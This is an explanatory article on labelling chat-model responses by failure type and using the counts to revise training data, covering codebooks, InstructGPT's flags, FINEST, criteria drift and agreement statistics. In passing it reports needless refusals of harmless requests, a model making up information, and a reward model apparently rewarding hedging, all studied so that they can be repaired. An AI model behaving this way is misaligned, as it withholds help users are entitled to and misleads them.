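# Labelling language model responses by type of failure, and using the labels to change training data

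## What does labelling a model's responses by failure type involve?

To label a language model's responses by failure type, a human annotator reads them one at a time and marks each with the faults it shows, such as "vague" or "factually wrong". These labels come from an organised list called a failure taxonomy, and annotators use a written codebook to decide when each one applies. Researchers then count the labels to find which faults recur, and use the results to guide which training examples they remove, rewrite or add before training the model further.

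Suppose a tenant asks a chat model how to word a complaint to a landlord about a broken boiler. The response opens with an apology, then gives five tips: stay polite, describe the problem clearly, mention dates, keep a copy, and follow up if nothing happens. Nothing in the response is false, but it contains none of the wording the tenant asked for.

An annotator who rates responses from 1 to 7 might give this one a 3. That number is useful for some purposes: it lets researchers compare this response with others, or follow an average from month to month. But a fluent, specific letter that cited a non-existent law might also get a 3. An annotator working with labels would mark the boiler response "vague" and "needless apology", and each label suggests something to do. For the vagueness, researchers could write training examples in which a request for wording gets actual wording. For the apology,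 they could search the existing training responses for ones that open the same way and cut the opening. These are different jobs, and nothing about a 3 would lead anyone to either of them. (The labels only suggest the repairs. The vagueness may turn out to have some other source.)

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) made the same complaint about rating scales in general, that a rating does not show why a text received it or which part is at fault.

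### Where training data can be changed

Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage uses different data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

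A hundred labelled responses don't help much in deciding which of billions of pretraining documents to change, so developers make most repairs in the later stages of training, called post-training.

The first of these is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses and learns to reproduce such responses word by word. In this stage, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method became standard, on about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). If the example responses are full of generic tips, the model learns to write them too.

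Next come preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From the pairs, a second model, the reward model, learns to give any response a numerical score $r$. Its training ties the gap between two scores to the chance that an annotator would prefer response A to response B:

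$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 2 therefore means a predicted preference of about 88%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the SFT version. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also describes a shorter method, direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop.

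Developers also train newer models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. A program can't check a letter to a landlord in that way, so vagueness and poor tone mostly come from the SFT examples and the preference pairs.

Whether to change the preference pairs or the SFT examples depends on the fault. A preference pair records that one response beat another but not why, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that it may also hide how strong the preference was. If annotators happened to favour responses that apologised, the reward model will have learned to reward apologies, and the pairs need changing. Reinforcement learning, however, only works on responses the model already produces at least sometimes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls it "a sculptor, not a source". A model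 that never drafts a letter when a tenant asks for wording probably needs SFT examples of such letters before any reward can help.

### What a label attaches to

The simplest label applies to a whole response. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, combined ratings with tick boxes for problems such as incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. A label can also apply to a span, a stretch of text within the response. Dou and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the smallest span that contained a problem, choose one of ten error types, grade its severity and explain the choice in writing. They wanted the smallest span because an analyst can later widen a label to the sentence or paragraph, but cannot narrow one that is too wide. The annotators marked more than 41,000 spans in 1,300 paragraphs, each written by a language model or a person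 to continue a news sentence. The study compared existing models and did not retrain any of them to remove the errors.

The apology in the boiler response suits a span label because it is one sentence, and a researcher can delete any similar sentences they find in the training data. The vagueness is harder to locate because it comes from missing information, which an annotator cannot highlight, so a label on the whole response fits better.

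Marking spans also takes more effort and leaves more room for disagreement about where a fault begins and ends. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), separate rounds of human annotation of the same translations reached at most 0.51 on a measure of span overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Marked spans also don't determine the verdict on the whole text. The copy-editors in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) first judged whether a text as a whole read as "slop", meaning low-quality machine writing, and then marked spans. They could mark faults even in a text they had not judged to be slop.

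Researchers also have to decide how many labels a response may carry. If annotators may choose only one, they will probably call the boiler response vague, and the apology will not be counted. If they give every label that applies, both faults are counted, and the prevalences (the share of responses showing each failure) can add up to more than 100%. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, a guide for developers who test applications built on language models, advise beginners to note the first failure they see, because an early error can cause later ones. They also allow tagging all independent failures where feasible. The first-failure rule makes sense for a long task where a wrong search result spoils everything after it. It would work badly for the boiler response, because the first failure is the apology, which matters less than the vagueness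 and did not cause it.

### Type and severity

A failure's type and its severity are separate judgements. The label "vague" applies both to generic tips about a complaint letter, which waste a tenant's time, and to equally generic tips in answer to a question about a smell of gas, which could get someone hurt.

Research on machine translation has for years recorded an error's category separately from its severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), annotators gave each translation error a category and a severity, which was major for real errors, minor for imperfections and neutral for purely subjective opinions. The researchers left out a fourth level, "critical", because its meaning depended too much on context. In their scoring, a minor error counted 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a passage so bad that it was not a translation at all 25. The guidelines in *The Devil is in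 the Errors* (2023) make clear that annotators who follow this scheme never give a quality score, because a formula computes one from their labels. Researchers can therefore get an overall score from labels with severities, but they cannot recover the labels if they have only scores.

Some scales blend the two judgements. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a benchmark in which language models grade factual errors, scores each response from 0 to 4. A response built around a wrong central claim gets 3.0, and one with a localised invention gets 3.5. The higher score partly reflects the kind of error (invention), not only how much damage it does, which makes the scale awkward to use for deciding what to repair.

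Severity is also hard to judge, even after an annotator has found the fault. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compared human and model evaluators of translations and found that both, including the trained experts, often located a major error but rated it too mildly. Unreliable severity ratings make it hard to set priorities, because a rare, dangerous failure may deserve attention before a common, trivial one, and counts alone would rank the common one first.

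### InstructGPT's ratings and flags

InstructGPT is an early large example of collecting ratings and labels together. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who saw one response at a time, gave it an overall rating from 1 to 7, and answered a set of yes/no questions, or flags, about it. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst.

Ouyang and colleagues list eleven flags. Four record whether the response failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, made up information, or satisfied an explicit constraint such as a length limit. The others cover sexual content, violent content, encouraging or failing to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected class, harmful advice, expressing an opinion, and expressing a moral judgment. Not every flag marks a failure, since satisfying a constraint is a success and expressing an opinion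 is a fault only in some settings. The researchers initially asked annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

InstructGPT did better on all four task flags than GPT-3, the base model it started from. It followed instructions and constraints more often, gave responses better suited to a customer assistant and made up less information. Most of the other faults were too rare in the sample to show a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's summary, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), adds that sexual or violent content, denigration and encouragement of abuse were equally uncommon in both models.

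The most interesting comparison involves the intermediate model, which had gone through SFT but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI published these shares, combined across model sizes:

| Flag | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information at a rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. Annotators gave InstructGPT higher overall ratings than the SFT model, even though it made up information more than twice as often. Someone who looked only at the 1-to-7 rating would have seen steady improvement and missed that the last stage of training partly reversed an earlier reduction in made-up information.

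A low fault count can also mislead, because a model that writes almost nothing gives annotators little to flag. On a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic and also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might have been writing very short or degenerate responses.

The project used the flags for measurement and the rankings to train the reward model. The list had no flag for vagueness or tone, so the boiler response might have received its rating of 3 and no flag, unless the annotator decided that five tips failed to follow the instruction.

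### The full cycle

Using labels to change training data takes eight steps. The numbers below are invented, to carry the boiler case through.

1. Researchers *sample* responses, perhaps a hundred, from real use or from prompts written for the purpose. They set other prompts aside, the held-out prompts, and keep them out of both diagnosis and training.
2. Annotators *read* each response alongside its prompt. If no taxonomy exists yet, they write free notes on what is wrong, which Husain and Shankar call open coding.
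3. They group the notes into named failure types (axial coding) and *label* the responses. At this point they record what they see and leave the explanation for later, as *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a practitioner's blog post, advises. "Gives tips where the user asked for wording" is an observation. "Trained on too many advice columns" is a guess.
4. They *count*. Say 34 of the 100 responses are vague and 6 contain a needless apology.
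5. Researchers look for the *cause* of the common failures, which may lie in the SFT examples, in the preference pairs or outside the training data altogether.
6. They *change the data* to match, for instance by replacing lists of tips with drafted letters.
7. They *retrain* the model on the new data.
8. Annotators *label again*, using the same codebook on responses to the held-out prompts. They apply every label and not just "vague", since a repair can make something else worse, as InstructGPT's made-up information suggests.

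The fifth step is the most open to error. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote a paragraph on why no one could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging as a result. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, and offered several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts contained a false premise. The first fault seemed to call for different preference judgements and the second for new prompts, though both diagnoses were suspicions rather than test results.

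Changing the training data may not always be the right fix. When Dou and colleagues had GPT-3 always choose the most likely next word, its text had more errors marked in it than a much smaller model's. Adding a penalty for repeating words reduced the errors to about the level of human writing, without retraining.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a precaution that is useful in the eighth step. They split their prompts by customer, so that no customer supplied prompts for both training and testing. If the same tenant's boiler questions appeared in both sets, a model could seem to have stopped giving vague answers when it had only learned to answer that tenant's questions.

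Developers usually go through more than one round of training and testing. Bengio and colleagues describe them as alternating between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, then updating it after release in response to problems users run into.

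## How do vagueness, unhelpfulness and poor tone become labels?

Before annotators can count vague, unhelpful or badly toned responses, they need a definition of each fault that two people could apply to the same response with the same result. Some researchers develop these definitions by reading responses and grouping the faults they find. Others start with an idea of a good response, split it into parts and define a failure for each part.

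### Building the list from the responses

Husain and Shankar recommend starting by reading the responses and writing notes on them. They adapted this stage, called open coding, from a method in qualitative research. For responses to a batch of tenants' questions, the notes might include "gives tips, wanted a draft", "could be about any complaint", "tells her to see a solicitor and stops", "says sorry three times" and "explains what a boiler is". Nobody has yet decided which of these notes describe the same type of failure.

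In axial coding, the annotator groups the notes into types of failure. The first two notes probably describe the same failure, which can be labelled "vague". The third describes a refusal, and the fourth concerns tone. The last is harder to place because explaining what a boiler is could count as irrelevant information or as condescension. The first label suggests cutting material from the training responses, while the second suggests changing how they address the user. Husain and Shankar call this grouping the most important step. A language model can propose groups, but *Error analysis to find failure modes*, a write-up of their course, says a person must review and define them. It also recommends turning each failure type into a yes-or-no question, because it is too easy to leave the differences between scores on a 1-to-5 scale unclear.

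Husain and Shankar would ideally give the job to one expert in the subject, a "benevolent dictator", rather than a committee. For the tenants, this might be a housing adviser, who would notice an omission in a letter that most readers would miss. Using one person also keeps the definitions consistent. However, any type of problem the expert overlooks will be missing from the list. For example, an adviser who reads legal jargon all day may never write a note about it.

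In their guide, revised in September 2026, Husain and Shankar also suggest using an AI agent to sort the responses into clusters and pick a varied sample to begin with. The expert annotates at least 30 responses before looking at any of the agent's suggestions. The agent then searches the remaining responses for likely cases of the failures the expert has described, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. Husain and Shankar don't explain this order, but it presumably stops the expert from adopting the agent's categories before forming their own. Their advice to note only the first failure in each response has a drawback at this stage too, because a fault that usually comes second may never get a category.

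A list that suits one expert may be useless to other annotators. Dou and colleagues wanted members of the public to do their labelling, so they drafted error types from linguistic analysis and from errors they had seen, then revised the draft over several pilot rounds. In the pilots, 30 crowd workers made 750 annotations of 60 paragraphs. The researchers aimed for types that an ordinary reader could apply after one or two hours of training, and ended with ten:

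- *Language errors:* faulty grammar or usage, straying from the prompt, redundancy, self-contradiction and incoherence.
- *Factual errors:* bad arithmetic, wrong facts and violations of common sense.
- *Reader issues:* claims the reader would have to look up, and technical jargon.

Workers then took a $40 training test and needed 90 points out of 100 to join the main study.

The reader issues cover text that stops a reader, even if nothing is wrong with it. Human-written news paragraphs received more of these two labels than any model's text, so a high count doesn't mean the writing is bad. None of the ten types covers vagueness or tone. The models in that study were only continuing news sentences, so they had little chance to be unhelpful. A list built from responses only includes failures that the prompts gave the model a chance to make.

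### Starting from a theory: FINEST

*FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) worked in the other direction, from abstract qualities to specific error types. It dealt with sensitive questions, which models often answer in generalities. Asked whether terminally ill people should have a right to euthanasia, for example, a model may describe euthanasia in general and say little about the terminally ill. The researchers turned harmlessness into a category called Content and divided helpfulness into Logic (sound and efficient reasoning) and Appropriateness (answering the question as asked). They then gave each category its own error types, several of them adapted from earlier research. The last column shows how often each type appeared in 30,000 responses.

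| Category | Error type | What it marks | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Non-inclusive (opinion) | Does not respect other views on the question | 67.7% |
| Content | Predictive | Predicts the future as if it were certain | 7.1% |
| Content | Non-inclusive (social group) | Does not respect diverse social groups | 6.7% |
| Content | Social norm violation | Goes against ethical values or social conventions | 4.6% |
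| Logic | Missing step | Omits something needed to reach the conclusion | 75.1% |
| Logic | Incoherence | Sentences contradict each other or do not follow | 48.9% |
| Logic | Off-focus | Includes unnecessary information | 42.0% |
| Logic | Repetition | Repeats content or phrases needlessly | 32.4% |
| Appropriateness | Unresponsive | Gives no clear answer | 27.3% |
| Appropriateness | Non-contextual | Misses the context of the question | 13.6% |

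GPT-4o did this labelling, working from example evaluations written by ten people with a background in linguistics. The responses came from three older models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Orion-14B-Chat, answering questions in Korean. The researchers gave each model every question three times, telling it to agree, to disagree or to answer freely. They had therefore asked for a one-sided response in about two thirds of cases, which helps explain the 67.7% in the first row. Among the free answers, the figure was still 53.0%.

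Five of the researchers checked 53 randomly chosen samples and judged 80.2% of GPT-4o's feedback "acceptable", which included both correct feedback and "excessive" feedback that flagged errors that weren't there. They reasoned that missing an error does more harm than flagging a false one when the aim is to improve a response. That is reasonable for rewriting, but it is a serious problem for counting errors, because every false alarm inflates the prevalence. They found that GPT-4o's labels tended to overstate logical errors especially, often by flagging a gap that the response filled a few sentences later. The shares for missing steps and incoherence are therefore probably too high.

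The researchers next had GPT-4o rewrite 3,000 of the responses in four ways. In one, it simply tried to improve the response. In another, it also saw the definitions of the error types. In the other two, it received feedback on each response, either as error labels with explanations or as a score from 1 to 7 for each category, with reasons. The figures show the change in the share of sentences flagged for an error.

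| What GPT-4o had to work with | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response alone | −10% | −9% | −21% |
| Definitions only | −35% | −7% | −14% |
| Error labels with explanations | −38% | −12% | −24% |
| Scores with explanations | −29% | −16% | −33% |

Definitions alone helped a lot with Content, but did slightly worse than no guidance on the other two categories. Feedback on the particular response did better. Scores beat error labels in two of the three categories, which counts slightly against using a taxonomy of errors. However, the scores came with written reasons that often described the same faults as the labels, so the explanation may have mattered more than the format.

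GPT-4o did the rewriting and also measured these gains. Professional annotators separately compared 150 of the score-based rewrites with the originals and preferred the rewrite 88.0% of the time. They did not compare the rewrites with ones made without the taxonomy, so the 88.0% can't show how much the taxonomy contributed. The researchers propose using the feedback in training, but they did not fine-tune any model. The study only shows that better instructions produce better rewrites.

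A worked example in the FINEST paper shows how a list of labels drawn from theory can go wrong. Asked whether people in Korea view homosexuality negatively, the model's original response mentioned a ban in military criminal law and called it a representative example of discrimination. GPT-4o labelled that sentence "predictive", although it concerns a law already in force. The response also cited the legalisation of same-sex marriage as a sign of progress, but South Korea had not legalised it. No FINEST label covers false statements, because the researchers left honesty out as too hard to measure automatically.

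The score-based rewrite answers the question by saying that attitudes are still partly negative but improving. It is better than the original by the FINEST categories, but vaguer in one respect. It drops the military law, the original's most concrete detail, and adds that some people disapprove for religious or cultural reasons and that views vary from person to person, which would be true of almost any country.

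### Testing for vagueness

In *LaMDA*, a paper on an early Google chat model, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested for vagueness by having crowd workers judge whether each reply was specific to its context. In an example from their instructions, someone says "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it "could be used in dozens of different contexts", but a reply about not getting enough of Roger Federer is specific.

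They needed the question because their other main test, whether a reply makes sense, favours noncommittal replies. Earlier researchers had tested a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Annotators judged 70% of its replies sensible, a higher share than some large dialogue models achieved.

An annotator can apply the test by imagining a different prompt. If the tenant had written about a noisy neighbour or a parcel that never arrived, the same five tips, from staying polite to following up, would have applied equally well, so the boiler response is vague.

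The test has a weakness, which the LaMDA researchers noticed. Asked how to throw a ball, a model could reply that you first pick it up and then throw it. This reply passes because it is clearly about throwing a ball, but it is useless. To catch such cases, the researchers added a third question, whether the reply is interesting. For requests like the tenant's, a stricter version of the original test may work better, in which the labeller ignores whatever the response copied from the prompt and asks whether the rest would fit elsewhere. The ball reply would fail this version, because "pick it up first" applies to many other objects.

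A response is vague only if it is general and the prompt called for something specific. If someone who runs a community centre wants a handout on writing complaints, for tenants with all kinds of problems, the right response is five general tips, not a finished letter about a boiler. It helps if annotators decide whether the prompt calls for something specific before they read the response.

Labellers also need a rule for doubtful cases. The LaMDA instructions told crowd workers to choose "not specific" if they were unsure, which produces a higher count of vague responses than the opposite rule would. Either rule is workable as long as it stays the same throughout the labelling.

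### Dividing up "unhelpful"

"Unhelpful" is too broad to be a label. A refusal and a letter with a missing paragraph are both unhelpful, but training examples that fix one would not fix the other. Four narrower labels cover most cases. An *unresponsive* response does not attempt what the user asked for. An *off-context* response attempts it but misunderstands the user's situation or overlooks an important detail of it. An *incomplete* response handles the situation correctly but does not finish the task. A *needless refusal* declines a request that the model could safely have fulfilled.

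FINEST offers a way to tell unresponsive answers from off-context ones. GPT-4o often missed failures of this kind that people spot easily, so Oh and colleagues first had another model split each question into a core question and its details. "Should cosmetic surgery be banned to encourage teenagers to accept their natural appearance?" became the core question "Should cosmetic surgery be banned?" and two details, teenagers and accepting their natural appearance. A human annotator can do the same. A response that misses the core question is unresponsive, and one that answers it but ignores the teenagers is off-context.

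The label "incomplete" needs a firm limit, because any answer could include more. GPT-4o marked 75.1% of responses for a missing step, which suggests that labellers overuse the label without such a limit. A workable limit is to count an omission only if the prompt asked for the missing content or the task can't succeed without it.

### Dividing up "poor tone"

Tone has the same problem. Here too four labels go a long way: flattery, preaching, needless apology and wrong formality.

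For the first three, the annotator can imagine deleting the phrase. If the user would lose no information and no ordinary courtesy, the phrase is a candidate for a label. "What a great question!" is a candidate, but "Photographing the boiler was a good idea, because it shows the date" is not, because the praise tells the tenant why the photo is worth keeping. Agreeing with something false to please the user is a fault of content and needs a separate label from flattery.

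The label for preaching must include the word "unasked". InstructGPT's annotators had a flag for any response that expressed a moral judgement, which would also apply to a good answer to someone who wanted a moral opinion. Warning about consequences is also different from preaching. It is useful to tell a tenant that withholding rent could lead to eviction, but usually not to tell them to consider the landlord's feelings.

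The wrong level of formality can't be fixed by deleting a few words, because it runs through the whole text. The annotator has to consider who will read each part. For example, a tenant's complaint letter should be formal because a landlord, and possibly a court, will read it. The sentences around the letter are for the tenant, who may have written the request in lower case with no punctuation and would find it odd to be addressed as "Dear Sir or Madam".

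### A small codebook

Annotators have the most trouble with borderline cases, so besides a definition, a codebook entry needs a clear example, a near miss that looks like the failure but isn't, and a rule for resolving the most common confusion. The entries below are invented for questions like the tenant's.

| Label | Apply it when the response… | Example | Near miss | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
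| Vague | would fit dozens of other prompts, though this one calls for something specific | "Explain the problem clearly" | A full letter followed by "keep a copy" | Judge the response as a whole, not its most general line |
| Unresponsive | does not attempt what the user asked for | A history of tenancy law | A clumsy letter | A bad attempt is still an attempt |
| Off-context | gets the situation wrong or omits a detail that matters | A letter about a leaking roof | A letter that leaves out the boiler's brand | Do not add this label to a response already marked vague |
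| Incomplete | lacks something the user requested or the task requires | A complaint that never asks for a repair | A blank where the user gave no name | Do not count extras that would merely be nice |
| Needless refusal | declines a harmless request | "I can't help with legal matters" | A letter, then the number of an advice line | If it does the task, it is not a refusal |
| Flattery | praises the user without giving information | "What a great question!" | Praise with a useful reason | Delete it and see what the user loses |
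| Preaching | gives moral advice nobody asked for | "Landlords have feelings too" | A warning about the risk of eviction | Consequences for the user do not count |
| Needless apology | apologises repeatedly, or for something the model did not do | "I apologise for this distressing situation" | One short clause of sympathy | An apology for the model's own error is fine |
| Wrong formality | uses a register that does not suit the reader | "Hi mate, boiler's bust" in the letter | A chatty line before a formal letter | Judge each part by who will read it |

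Suppose a tenant asks how to word a complaint, explaining that the boiler failed nine days ago, the landlord has ignored two texts and there is a baby in the flat.

One model's response begins with "What a great question!" and advises the tenant to be firm but polite, explain the problem, mention any dates and keep a copy. An annotator labels it as vague and as flattery, but not as unresponsive, because advice about wording is an attempt at what the tenant asked for. The response also ignores the baby, but the annotator doesn't add an off-context label, because a response this general ignores every detail and the extra label would count the same fault twice.

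A second model writes a formal letter that describes the broken boiler, the nine days and the unanswered texts, and says that the tenant is disappointed. It never asks the landlord to repair anything and doesn't mention the baby, a detail that matters because it makes the repair more urgent. Below the letter, the model adds that kindness goes a long way and that landlords are under pressure too. The annotator marks the response incomplete, off-context and preaching.

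A third response opens with "That sounds hard with a baby in the flat". Its letter includes all the facts and asks for an engineer within two days, with blanks for the names and address. The last line suggests contacting a housing adviser if the landlord still doesn't reply. The response comes close to three labels, but none applies, because the sympathy is a single clause, the blanks are for details the tenant didn't give, and the referral comes after the task is done.

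Counting labels is a poor substitute for judging a response as a whole. The second response has three labels and the first has two, but most tenants would prefer the second, which they could fix by adding two sentences.

### Why definitions shift as annotators read

People change their minds about what counts as a failure while they are labelling, so the codebook can't be written once and then applied. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine people who build products with language models grade outputs from GPT-3.5. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants chose their criteria, gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and thought aloud as they went.

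Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Others had trouble with the rule against hashtags, which all the participants had. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike altogether, while another only wanted the "#" removed. The participant who wanted Nike left out worked out what the rule meant only after grading several outputs.

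The researchers describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Two participants had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found it useful. Another wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first, close to Husain and Shankar's 30. Three people also found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted to grade one criterion at a time. Annotators with nine labels may well have the same difficulty. Going through the batch once for each group of labels takes longer, but makes an annotator who is looking for vagueness less likely to overlook an apology.

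The researchers think the definitions would keep changing even if people graded for longer, because participants were adapting the criteria to what the model produced. The study was too small and short to test this, with nine volunteers who each spent at most 40 minutes on the task. But the researchers' reasoning does hold whenever the model changes, since a new model can fail in ways that nobody has written a rule for.

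*Error analysis to find failure modes* treats shifting definitions as a welcome sign that annotators understand their data better. That is right for a new failure type, or for a rule like the one about hashtags that turns out to have two meanings. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is more doubtful. The looser rule is better if one stray common noun does the user no harm, but if the annotator loosened it because so many outputs were failing, the standard in effect depends on what the model already produces. The same could easily happen with vagueness, since an annotator who has read forty lists of tips may start to pass the ones that are a bit less generic than the rest. One safeguard is to write down a reason for every change to the codebook, and to accept only reasons that concern the user.

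One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This is understandable, but it leaves labels that the grader doesn't agree with. It is better to change the definition and recheck the earlier responses.

### When the intended behaviour changes

Definitions can also change because the developer wants something different from the model. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, had a section that set a warm, empathetic and helpful default conversational style, and another on formatting. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI replaced it with guidance that follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial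 AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI removed most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found that material on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity had been removed or shortened under the heading of deleted style guidance. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, but he considered the two documents similar overall in philosophy and practice.

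Annotators would use "vague" and "incomplete" much as before, but a label such as "cold", for a curt reply to someone in distress, would lose the rule that most obviously supported it. They could probably still justify it under care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attention to people's circumstances and to social norms. But care is a broader principle, so they would likely apply the label to a different set of replies.

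The "off-context" label would cover more failures. Newsroom America also describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If the tenant had mentioned the baby a week earlier, a letter that left the baby out might now count as a failure. An annotator who sees only one prompt and one response could not detect that failure, so the developer would have to change what annotators see as well as the codebook. The rule would also need limits because, according to Mowshowitz's summary, models should not overgeneralise from a user's history, override the details of a request or give away private information.

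Failure counts may rise right after a revision like this, even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully match the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters. OpenAI also scores its models on how well they follow the Spec, including its aims for personality and tone, and has published results ranging from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Readers need to know which version of the Spec OpenAI used to interpret these scores.

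### Which responses to label again

If annotators change a definition without relabelling old responses, their old and new counts use different definitions. In the invented boiler example, 34 of 100 responses were labelled vague. Suppose the annotators later narrow the definition so that 10 of those 34 would no longer count as vague, then use it to label 100 responses from a retrained model. If the model is exactly as vague as before, the count will still fall from 34 to 24, and the model will seem to have improved.

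They don't always have to reread all 100 responses when they change the labels. If they narrow "vague", they need to reread only the 34 responses that carry the label, since no others can gain it. If they broaden it, they need to reread the other 66. Splitting "vague" into two labels requires rereading the 34, and merging it with another label requires no rereading. If they move the line between "vague" and "off-context", they should reread every response that has either label. A completely new label requires rereading all 100, because nobody was looking for that fault the first time.

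When the intended behaviour changes, the same work is needed only if someone is still using the old labels. Labels that serve as the baseline for judging a retrained model, or that researchers still use to choose training examples, have to match the new standard. If the labels led to a repair that is now finished, they can stay as a record. In either case, the old labels are worth keeping, each with a note of the codebook version, so that a later reader can tell whether the model or the rule changed.

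A new model doesn't make the old labels wrong, because the old responses and the codebook haven't changed. If the new model's responses lead annotators to add or change a definition, they need to relabel the old responses to compare the two models.

The larger the project, the harder it is to relabel everything when the label definitions drift. *Error analysis to find failure modes* estimates that writing notes on 100 responses takes around an hour, so a small team can revise its codebook several times and start again each time. Dou and colleagues collected 13,000 annotations at $3.50 each. Repeating them would have cost about $45,000, so they had good reason to make their revisions in pilots, on 60 paragraphs, before the main study.

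## How far do annotators agree on such labels?

To check whether a codebook works, researchers have two people label the same batch of responses separately and then compare the results.

Suppose two annotators each read 100 responses to tenants' questions and mark the ones with poor tone. The numbers are invented.

| | B marks poor tone | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A marks poor tone | 5 | 10 |
| A does not | 10 | 75 |

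The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 responses, but 75 of those are responses that neither marked. At least one annotator marked the other 25, and both marked only 5 of these.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for agreement that could have come about by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of responses on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Each annotator marks 15% of the responses. If they marked at random, both would mark 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, and neither would mark 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

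The statistician Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which he sets out in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*. The formula has the same form but a different term for chance agreement. For a yes-or-no label, this term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of responses that the annotators mark. In the example it is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.255, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255), or about 0.73.

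So the same 100 responses give 0.22 or 0.73. A common scale by Landis and Koch, reproduced in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, would label 0.22 "fair" and 0.73 "substantial". Landis and Koch devised these bands for kappa and acknowledged that they were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

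### Why the two measures part

If poor tone were common, kappa and AC1 would not differ. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, both annotators mark 40, each alone marks 10, and neither marks the other 40. Raw agreement is still 80%, both chance terms are 0.5, and both measures come to 0.6. As a label gets rarer, kappa's chance term rises towards 1, because two people who hardly ever mark anything will nearly always agree, while AC1's chance term falls towards 0. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the trouble with kappa starts when one of two outcomes exceeds about 60%, so it affects any failure found in fewer than 40% of responses, which includes most entries in most codebooks.

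The formulas rest on different assumptions about how annotators work. Kappa's chance term would be correct if annotators guessed on every response, each applying the label at their own usual rate. Gwet objects that annotators guess only on hard cases, if at all, so only those cases can produce agreement by chance. Since nobody knows which cases were hard, AC1 estimates their number from how often annotators use the label. In effect, it assumes more guessing for a label applied half the time than for a rare one.

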